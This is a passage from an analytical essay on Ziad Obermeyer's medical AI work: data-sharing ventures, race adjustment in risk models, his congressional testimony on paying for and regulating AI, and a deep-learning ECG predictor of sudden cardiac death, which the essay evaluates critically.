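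That is a good argument against assuming that secrecy does no harm, but it doesn't show how much access to allow. The patients whose records leak may not be the ones who benefit, and Obermeyer did not say in these interviews whether patients should be able to refuse to share their records. It is also unclear how many deaths the missing tools would prevent. The data needed for the heart-attack algorithm were available by 2019, and there is still no evidence that using it helps patients.

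### Nightingale and Dandelion

Obermeyer co-founded two organisations to make data easier to get. TIME reported that Nightingale Open Science, the non-profit, launched in 2021 with $6 million. It works with hospitals to link X-rays, ECGs and biopsy slides to what later happened to patients, removes identifying details and lets researchers use the data free on its cloud platform. In one project, staff digitised breast cancer slides that had been sitting unused in a hospital basement and linked them to medical records and a cancer registry.

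Nightingale was modelled on ImageNet, a huge public collection of labelled photographs that had let researchers compete to build better image-recognition software. According to Shaywitz, Obermeyer approached 200 health systems and only five agreed to take part. TIME names Emory University and Boston's Brigham and Women's Hospital among the partners, so Nightingale has drawn partly on the kind of academic centre that already dominates the field.

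Obermeyer told Williams that he had been frustrated by how small Nightingale was. Dandelion Health, the for-profit company he co-founded in 2020, has agreements with a handful of large, non-academic health systems, chosen for the diversity of their patients and equipment. A developer might ask for 50,000 mammograms with at least five years of follow-up. Dandelion assembles the de-identified data and leases access to them, and the developer owns any product it builds but not the data. The health systems get a share of the revenue. Obermeyer said the company accepts only projects meant to benefit patients and turns away hedge funds.

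TIME wrote that Dandelion gives developers data "at no cost", which contradicts Obermeyer's description of leasing. The magazine may have confused leasing with a separate free service, in which Dandelion runs a developer's algorithm on its own data and reports how well the algorithm performs overall and for different groups. Obermeyer said in April 2023 that the service would start soon, and by February 2024 it was operating with money from two foundations.

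As a co-founder of Dandelion, he has a financial interest that bears directly on his public arguments, because the company can sell more if developers need more data or regulators demand more independent testing. His complaints about access are still credible, because they match other researchers' experience and he also made them about his academic work. But hospitals could also pool data through public bodies, and listeners should know that he has a stake in a company offering an alternative.

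### When an algorithm should know a patient's race

Even when researchers can get medical records, the records may be less complete for some groups than for others. This led Obermeyer to a more qualified view of race adjustment, which means including a patient's race in a medical formula. On the Commonwealth Fund podcast, he said it was "really bad" to build in assumptions like the idea that Black patients have smaller lungs, but he then described a case where he would want an algorithm to be given a patient's race.

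Doctors use family history to decide who needs early screening for breast cancer. Reporting no family history is somewhat reassuring for a woman whose relatives had good access to care, because a doctor would probably have diagnosed any cancer they had. It is less reassuring for a Black woman whose relatives had worse access. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 women, ten have a relative who had the disease, and that doctors diagnosed nine of those relatives in the first group and five in the second. In the first group, 1 of the 91 women who report no family history is wrong, compared with 5 of 95 in the second.

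Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested the idea on colorectal cancer, using data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history, 5.9% against 8.4%, although slightly more of them developed the cancer within ten years. The researchers compared a model that ignored race with one that included it in two places:

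log-odds of cancer = *a* + *b* × history + *c* × Black + *d* × (history × Black) + other risk factors

Here *c* lets risk differ between Black and White people who report no family history, and *d* lets a reported history count for more in one group than in the other.

| | Without race | With race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase in odds from a reported history, White participants | 1.26 times | 1.80 times |
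| Increase in odds from a reported history, Black participants | 1.26 times | 1.02 times |
| Black share of the half at highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy of ranking among Black participants (0.5 is chance) | 0.608 | 0.611 |

Black participants made up 69.1% of the sample, so the first model had slightly under-selected them. Adding race corrected the model's underestimates of their risk but barely improved how well it ranked individuals. Among participants who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer of similar White participants. Poor recording of family history does not explain the whole difference, which Zink and colleagues attributed partly to differences in screening, access to care and environment.

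They also warned that race adjustment can do harm when the label is biased. For example, a model that predicts medical costs could use race to lower Black patients' scores because they receive less care. Obermeyer's view therefore depends on choosing the right target first, as he also advised in his 2021 playbook. The breast cancer example is plausible, but they did not test it in this study.

### Asking Medicare to name a price

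On 8 February 2024 Obermeyer testified before the US Senate Finance Committee, which oversees Medicare and Medicaid. According to the committee's official record, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), its chairman, Ron Wyden, introduced him by citing the 2019 study. "Nobody is home. Nobody is watching," Wyden said, to explain how a biased product had spread so widely.

In his written statement, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) argued that better predictions could both improve health and save money, citing his work on heart attacks and sudden cardiac death. He then warned that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. He saw a similar danger in software that insurers use to refuse claims. If it learns from past refusals, it will repeat the unjust ones on a larger scale.

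He proposed that public programmes pay for AI, but only if it meets published criteria. Two of these resemble the playbook's checks: developers should state exactly what their algorithm predicts, and its accuracy should be tested both overall and in protected groups. The test would have to use completely independent data. The price should reflect the algorithm's value in years of life gained and later costs avoided.

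Obermeyer explained the economics more fully to Williams a few weeks later. He said developers worry about FDA clearance, but they worry more about whether anyone will pay. Medicare could announce what it would pay for an algorithm that reached a given level of performance in the whole population and in legally protected groups, so that investors would know what a successful product was worth. He said Medicare could do this "at zero cost" and that the price "almost doesn't matter."

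Both remarks are too simple. Announcing a price is free, but Medicare would still have to pay it, and a price set too low would attract nobody. Still, Peter Shen of the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers supported Obermeyer's view that uncertainty holds back investment. He told the senators at the same hearing that Medicare's inconsistent payments discouraged hospitals from adopting AI. Shen wanted five years of separate payments based on costs that manufacturers report. Obermeyer's proposal would be better for taxpayers, because it would reward developers for what an algorithm achieves rather than for what they spent on it.

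Measuring that achievement is harder. Independent data would not have shown how the heart-attack model performed in untested patients, because no hospital has test results for them. The Dutch score also shows that an accurate prediction may change nothing. Medicare would need evidence from trials like the one with Providence before it could put a sensible price on lives saved. Obermeyer had asked for such trials in 2023, but his written criteria for the Senate did not explicitly require them.

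For independent data, he suggested Dandelion's free testing service, which he described in a footnote disclosing that he co-founded the company. The main text said only that his work had led to collaborations with public and private organisations. He was open about the connection, but his proposal to the senators could increase demand for his own company's services.

### A safe space for admitting mistakes

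Published criteria may not be enough if companies are afraid to look for faults in their own products. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor known for her work on medical malpractice, also testified at the hearing, and Williams saw a parallel with efforts to let doctors discuss their errors safely. Obermeyer agreed and said he wished AI companies had a safe space to acknowledge mistakes, although the idea sounded "kind of insane". He thought fear of lawsuits had made the maker of the risk score and other companies defensive.

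He did not say how this would work. A company might report a fault confidentially to a regulator in return for a chance to fix it, but someone would have to decide whether patients should be told and whether they could still sue. He also valued legal pressure. In 2023 he had said that law enforcement investigations of biased algorithms helped people inside organisations get resources for checking them, and he told the Senate that he had worked with state attorneys general. The two positions are compatible if the protection covers companies that look for problems and fix them promptly, while companies that ignore or conceal problems remain liable.

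## 2025 and 2026: sudden cardiac death, lower costs and federal policy

On 10 December 2025 Obermeyer testified before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives about how technology could make health care cheaper. In the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (2026), he concedes that new technology always seems to raise costs and tells the members to be suspicious of anyone who says AI is different. He then argues that AI is different because it can help doctors decide when to use other technology.

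His example was sudden cardiac death, in which the heart falls into a fatal rhythm without warning. He said it kills 300,000 Americans a year. An implanted defibrillator can shock the heart back into a normal rhythm, but doctors struggle to tell who needs one. Many people die without a defibrillator, while two-thirds of implanted devices never fire. Obermeyer's team had built an AI system that uses an ECG to estimate a patient's risk, and was starting to test it with Providence St. Patrick Hospital in Missoula, Montana, and rural hospitals nearby.

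### Three requests

Obermeyer (2025) made the full case in his written statement, *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, dated 6 December. He asked first for faster access to data. US privacy law allows two ways to de-identify health records. One, called Safe Harbor, is a checklist of details to remove. The other requires an expert to judge that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. It is unclear how the checklist applies to images and doctors' notes, so companies pay consultants to work out a new approach each time. Obermeyer wanted the health department to approve fast, reliable methods that anyone could use, and to stop vendors of medical records software from restricting access or charging too much. He also asked federal agencies to deliver data in "days, not months".

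When the chairman, Eric Burlison, asked how to keep the data secure, Obermeyer said the trade-off between access and safety came largely from old technology. He said modern systems and strict law enforcement could offer "the best of both worlds". He was more confident than in his earlier interviews, where he accepted that some privacy risk would always remain. Better systems reduce that risk, but prosecuting someone after a leak doesn't make the records private again.

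His second request was for Congress to exempt all predictive algorithms from device regulation if they meet risk-based standards for performance and safety. The law makes the FDA, which clears medical devices for sale, treat software like a physical device, with some odd results. An algorithm that reads ECGs counts as a device, while one that uses laboratory results for the same purpose is exempt. Obermeyer put the cost of approval at nearly $1 million. Until Congress changes the law, he said, the FDA should concentrate on whether an algorithm accurately predicts what its developer claims. The test data should represent the whole population and must not include data used to train the algorithm, since it may have learned quirks of that data that don't hold elsewhere.

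His third request was that CMS, which runs Medicare and Medicaid, pay for AI that improves care and cuts costs. He had proposed basing prices on value in 2024, and he now added a proposal for billing codes open to any company's product. He praised ACCESS, a new CMS programme for chronic disease that he thought would indirectly reward the use of AI, but wanted the agency to go further.

He cited a joint project between the American Heart Association and Dandelion as a model for testing algorithms, and again disclosed that he co-founded Dandelion.

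### What politicians and the press made of it

Most of the hearing was an argument about health insurance subsidies, and both parties made use of his testimony. The Republican majority quoted his complaint about data access in its press release, the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2025), under a heading that attributes rising costs to "burdensome regulations imposed by the Biden Administration." Lucas (2025) used the same complaint in the conservative Daily Signal to support the headline *How Obama, Biden Regulations Slowed Technology Growth in Health Care*.

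The transcript doesn't support this. Obermeyer blamed "many layers of permissions and approvals" but didn't blame any administration. When Byron Donalds, a Republican, asked whether the Affordable Care Act left room for innovation, Obermeyer answered, "I do not know about the ACA specifically." Lucas does report that Obermeyer could not speak directly to the law, which undercuts the headline.

The dates don't fit the headline either. Obermeyer said it had taken ten years to get the data for his research on sudden death. He had already described the trained system to the Senate in February 2024, so the work must have begun by early 2014 and continued through Donald Trump's first term. Because he ended up doing the research in Sweden, American paperwork cannot explain the whole delay.

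Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, got Obermeyer to confirm that his testimony neither endorsed nor mentioned overriding state AI laws. Krishnamoorthi presented this as a sign that the White House's plan to override them was premature, but the omission is weak evidence for that. Emily Randall, another Democrat, was worried about a Medicare programme for reducing wasteful services. She asked whether AI needs independent oversight so that patients are not denied necessary care, and Obermeyer answered, "Absolutely."

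### How the wording changed

In his 2024 Senate statement, Obermeyer had also put sudden cardiac death first and called better health at lower cost "a rare combination". But he then warned that AI might do more harm than good, and spent several paragraphs on the biased risk score. In 2025 he gave racial bias one sentence in his written statement and mentioned it briefly aloud. The 2025 written statement refers to American leadership in AI throughout and cites the president's AI Action Plan three times.

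Much of this is due to the audience. Wyden (2024) introduced him to the senators by referring to the 2019 study. The House members had asked about costs, and Burlison introduced him by his job title.

In 2024 he wanted programmes that pay for AI to check its accuracy "both overall and in protected groups", but in the 2025 passage on payment he asks only for a certain level of predictive performance. This change could matter in practice. Elsewhere in the 2025 statement he still insists on data that represent everyone, but overall results from representative data can hide a failure in a small group. If 90 of every 100 people with a disease belong to one group and 10 to another, and an algorithm finds 72 of the 90 but only 4 of the 10, its overall rate of 76% would pass a 75% standard even though it misses most of the sick people in the smaller group. He may well have assumed that evaluators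 would look at each group separately, but a payment rule would have to require this explicitly.

### The ECG study

*An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, the research behind his example, appeared in *Nature* on 24 June 2026. Doctors choose patients for defibrillators mainly by using ultrasound to measure how much blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. In Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, Obermeyer said that many people who die suddenly either never had the ultrasound or had a normal result.

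He and his colleagues collected more than 440,000 ECGs from about 180,000 patients in Sweden and linked them to death certificates. They trained a neural network to predict from a ten-second recording whether the patient would die suddenly within a year. He called the network a "workhorse" with nothing interesting about it. The data mattered, especially the label, which recorded what happened to patients and not what cardiologists had decided. Death certificates are still an imperfect label, since some sudden deaths have causes that a defibrillator can't treat.

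The network flagged 2.2% of patients as high-risk, and 7% of them died suddenly each year. The ultrasound measure flagged 1.9%, and 4.6% of them died suddenly each year, according to HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026). The ultrasound measure missed 86.1% of the patients the network flagged, in many cases probably because they had never had the scan.

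The researchers then trained a second network to show what the first was responding to. It took a real ECG from a low-risk patient and redrew it step by step until the first network rated it high-risk. Many of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, but one was new: a slight slurring of the signal in aVL, one of the 12 views of the heart that a standard ECG records. Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told *Scientific American* that the team had "extracted new knowledge" from an AI model.

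This feature is only part of what the first network uses. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the study, the authors reported that predictive information was spread across all the views, even though the visible change was concentrated in one. Heart scans of some high-risk patients showed mild scarring, which might explain both the slurring and the deaths. Obermeyer called that link preliminary because nobody has confirmed it with biopsies.

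The team also looked for signs that these patients would benefit from treatment. Adjusting for age and sex, they fitted

risk of death = *a* + *b* × high-risk ECG + *c* × defibrillator + *d* × (high-risk ECG × defibrillator)

where *d* shows whether having a defibrillator makes more difference to people with a high-risk ECG. High-risk patients who had one were 54.4% less likely to die than expected. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because doctors may give defibrillators to people who are healthier in ways the records don't show. One referee asked for a clearer warning about this, and the authors added it.

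### Results outside Sweden

The researchers tested the network on data from the US and Taiwan without retraining it. The table gives the results they sent to the referees. These come from an earlier version of the network, which flagged 1.8% of Swedish patients instead of 2.2%.

| Data and outcome | Accuracy of ranking (0.5 is chance) | Share flagged | Flagged cases with the outcome | Share of all outcomes flagged |
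| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden, sudden cardiac death | 0.837 | 1.8% | 6.1% | 20.4% |
| Taiwan, sudden cardiac death | 0.769 | 5.4% | 6.7% | 22.4% |
| Sweden, dangerous arrhythmia | 0.743 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| US, dangerous arrhythmia | 0.792 | 22.6% | 10.9% | 64.3% |

The network clearly detected a real signal in all three countries, but a referee called these comparisons "forced" and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them. The US records show dangerous arrhythmias, which don't always kill. The Taiwanese sample consists of emergency patients, and the researchers chose how many people with and without cardiac arrest to include, so its percentages depend partly on that choice. The researchers agreed that these differences made the results harder to interpret, but kept the comparisons because no single definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect.

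The last row matters most for American policy. The network flagged more than a fifth of the US sample at the Swedish cut-off. The authors think this is mainly because the American patients were sicker. They add that US hospitals earn more when they document these arrhythmias, and so probably look harder for them. That makes the records more complete, but if doctors monitor their sickest patients most closely, it could also make the network look more accurate than it is. Obermeyer's 2021 playbook warned about labels that depend on who gets tested.

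The first row puts some of his testimony in perspective. He told the House that three Americans had died suddenly while he spoke, and that they might have lived if he had got his data a year sooner. At 300,000 deaths a year, three in five minutes is right. But the early version of the network flagged only about one in five of the Swedes who died, slightly more than the 18.1% that the ultrasound measure caught. His written claim that AI could have prevented "hundreds" of sudden deaths by the end of the session is harder to defend. At the same annual rate, about 34 Americans die this way each hour, and AI would have identified only some of them.

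He was more careful when the study came out. He told Scientific American that he wouldn't suggest getting a defibrillator just because the network rates someone's ECG as high-risk. Doctors could use the result to decide who needs more tests, he said, and "you don't have to believe the AI at all". This is sensible advice for people who have never had an ultrasound, but it is less helpful for someone whose ultrasound is normal, since he says the ultrasound misses many of those who die.

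Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles who was not involved, told the magazine that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators. *An ECG-based artificial intelligence model for assessment of sudden cardiac death risk* (Holmstrom, Chugh and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar model that his own group trained on 1,827 ECGs from people in the Portland area of Oregon who later suffered sudden cardiac death. Patient Care Online (2026) told primary care doctors that the *Nature* findings were "not yet practice-changing" and that randomised trials were still needed.

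### Whether better predictions would cost less

The ECG network probably would not save money on defibrillators. Among 100,000 patients like those in the study, the ultrasound measure would pick out 1,900 people and the network 2,200, with only about 300 people in both groups. If everyone picked out got a defibrillator, switching from the ultrasound to the network would require 300 more devices. Using both would require about 3,800, twice as many as the ultrasound alone.

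The network's group would include 154 sudden deaths a year, compared with 87 in the other group, so each defibrillator would probably do more good. That is better value for money, but the total bill would be higher unless doctors set a stricter cut-off. Obermeyer's heart-attack study better supports his promise of lower costs, because in its preferred estimate the hospital would do about half as many tests.

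Many of the new defibrillators would also never fire. At a constant risk of 7% a year, about 70% of high-risk patients would get through five years without a sudden cardiac death, even ignoring other causes of death. Obermeyer told the House that a device that never fires brings "zero benefit", but whether a device will fire is only clear in hindsight. In 2024 he wrote that up to one-third of patients never need their defibrillator, citing a 2004 study. His 2025 statement raised that to two-thirds, a figure from a 2016 paper.

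Obermeyer's promise of savings is consistent with his warning about the 2019 risk score, because the ECG network predicts deaths rather than costs, and he had argued before that preventing illness can save insurers money. But the payment system could make cost a target again. Obermeyer wants CMS to pay for AI that meets "specific cost reduction and quality improvement goals", and the quickest way to cut costs is to recommend less care. Patients who already struggle to get care are the least able to object. The quality goals would protect them only if CMS checked quality in those groups, and the 2025 payment proposal does not include that condition.

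### Accuracy, trials and the FDA

In his written statement, Obermeyer calls AI "quite easy to regulate" because anyone can compare its predictions with what happened. He adds in a footnote that this comparison measures only predictive accuracy, and that a randomised trial is needed to show how a tool affects patients' health. Yet in the main text he suggests that CMS and the FDA could approve and pay for a tool because it predicts a given outcome well enough. He was stricter in his spoken version, in which he asked CMS to pay for tools "shown to improve outcomes".

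The two positions are compatible if accuracy is enough to bring a tool to market and Medicare then uses the results of a trial to decide whether to keep paying for it. Obermeyer doesn't propose this sequence. Without it, Medicare could pay for a tool that is accurate but little used, like the Dutch emergency department score.

His letter to the referees also suggests that measuring accuracy is harder than he told Congress. Researchers rarely get even one dataset, he wrote, and when they get several, "the outcome variables often do not line up". An FDA reviewer would have to decide which row of the table above counts, and whether a cut-off that flags 22.6% of American patients is acceptable. Outsiders also need access to the algorithm. Another referee was satisfied with the revised paper but disappointed that the authors had not released the network's weights, the learned numbers needed to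 run it.

Evidence that Obermeyer himself cites could also support stricter review. He uses *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) and a second review to argue that FDA approval is expensive but uninformative, since many approved tools rest on small datasets from a single hospital. But if weak evidence already gets through, the FDA could instead require more evidence, including trials for tools that lead to surgery. Michelle Mello, who testified alongside him in 2024, took a position between the two. In *Michelle M. Mello's Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Finance* (2024), she recommended that Congress impose some guardrails to help hospitals and insurers use AI.

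Obermeyer's proposal would be stricter than current practice in that every tool would be tested on new, representative data. It would be more lenient toward tools that predict accurately on those data but lead doctors to operate on people who don't benefit. A reasonable compromise would be to accept accuracy alone for tools that only prompt another cheap test, and to require a trial before a prediction leads directly to an implant.

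In its next study, described in slides for a 2026 talk, his team plans to run the network on stored ECGs in Sweden, the US and Taiwan, then give some high-risk patients and a few low-risk ones a wearable monitor for two to four weeks. This would show whether the network finds dangerous arrhythmias in people nobody suspected of having them, but only a trial that randomly assigned treatment could show whether finding them saves lives.

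### The same network for drug companies

Obermeyer gave that talk, on AI in drug development, at the Liver Forum with Gossen, a colleague from Dandelion. Only the slides survive, titled *The reinvention of medicine with AI*, and they list Obermeyer as the company's chief science officer. The two speakers suggest that drug companies use AI to fill trials with high-risk patients, so that a trial needs fewer people to show an effect, and to search hospital records for new uses for existing drugs.

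In one example, they used an algorithm to measure liver fat on CT scans taken for other reasons. Of 951 patients who started a GLP-1 drug, such as the weight-loss drug semaglutide, 46% had a clinically meaningful drop in liver fat. The slides show no comparison group, so some of these patients might have improved without the drug.

Another slide shows the sudden-death network's predictions for people starting GLP-1 drugs. Changes in their predicted risk were almost unrelated to changes in their weight (correlation −0.055), which the speakers took as a sign that the drugs reduce sudden death in some way other than weight loss. But predicted risk is a proxy for deaths, because the network learned which ECGs tend to precede sudden death, and a drug could change someone's ECG without changing their actual risk. A company could use the predictions to choose which drugs to study, but it would still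 need to count deaths to find out whether a drug prevents them.
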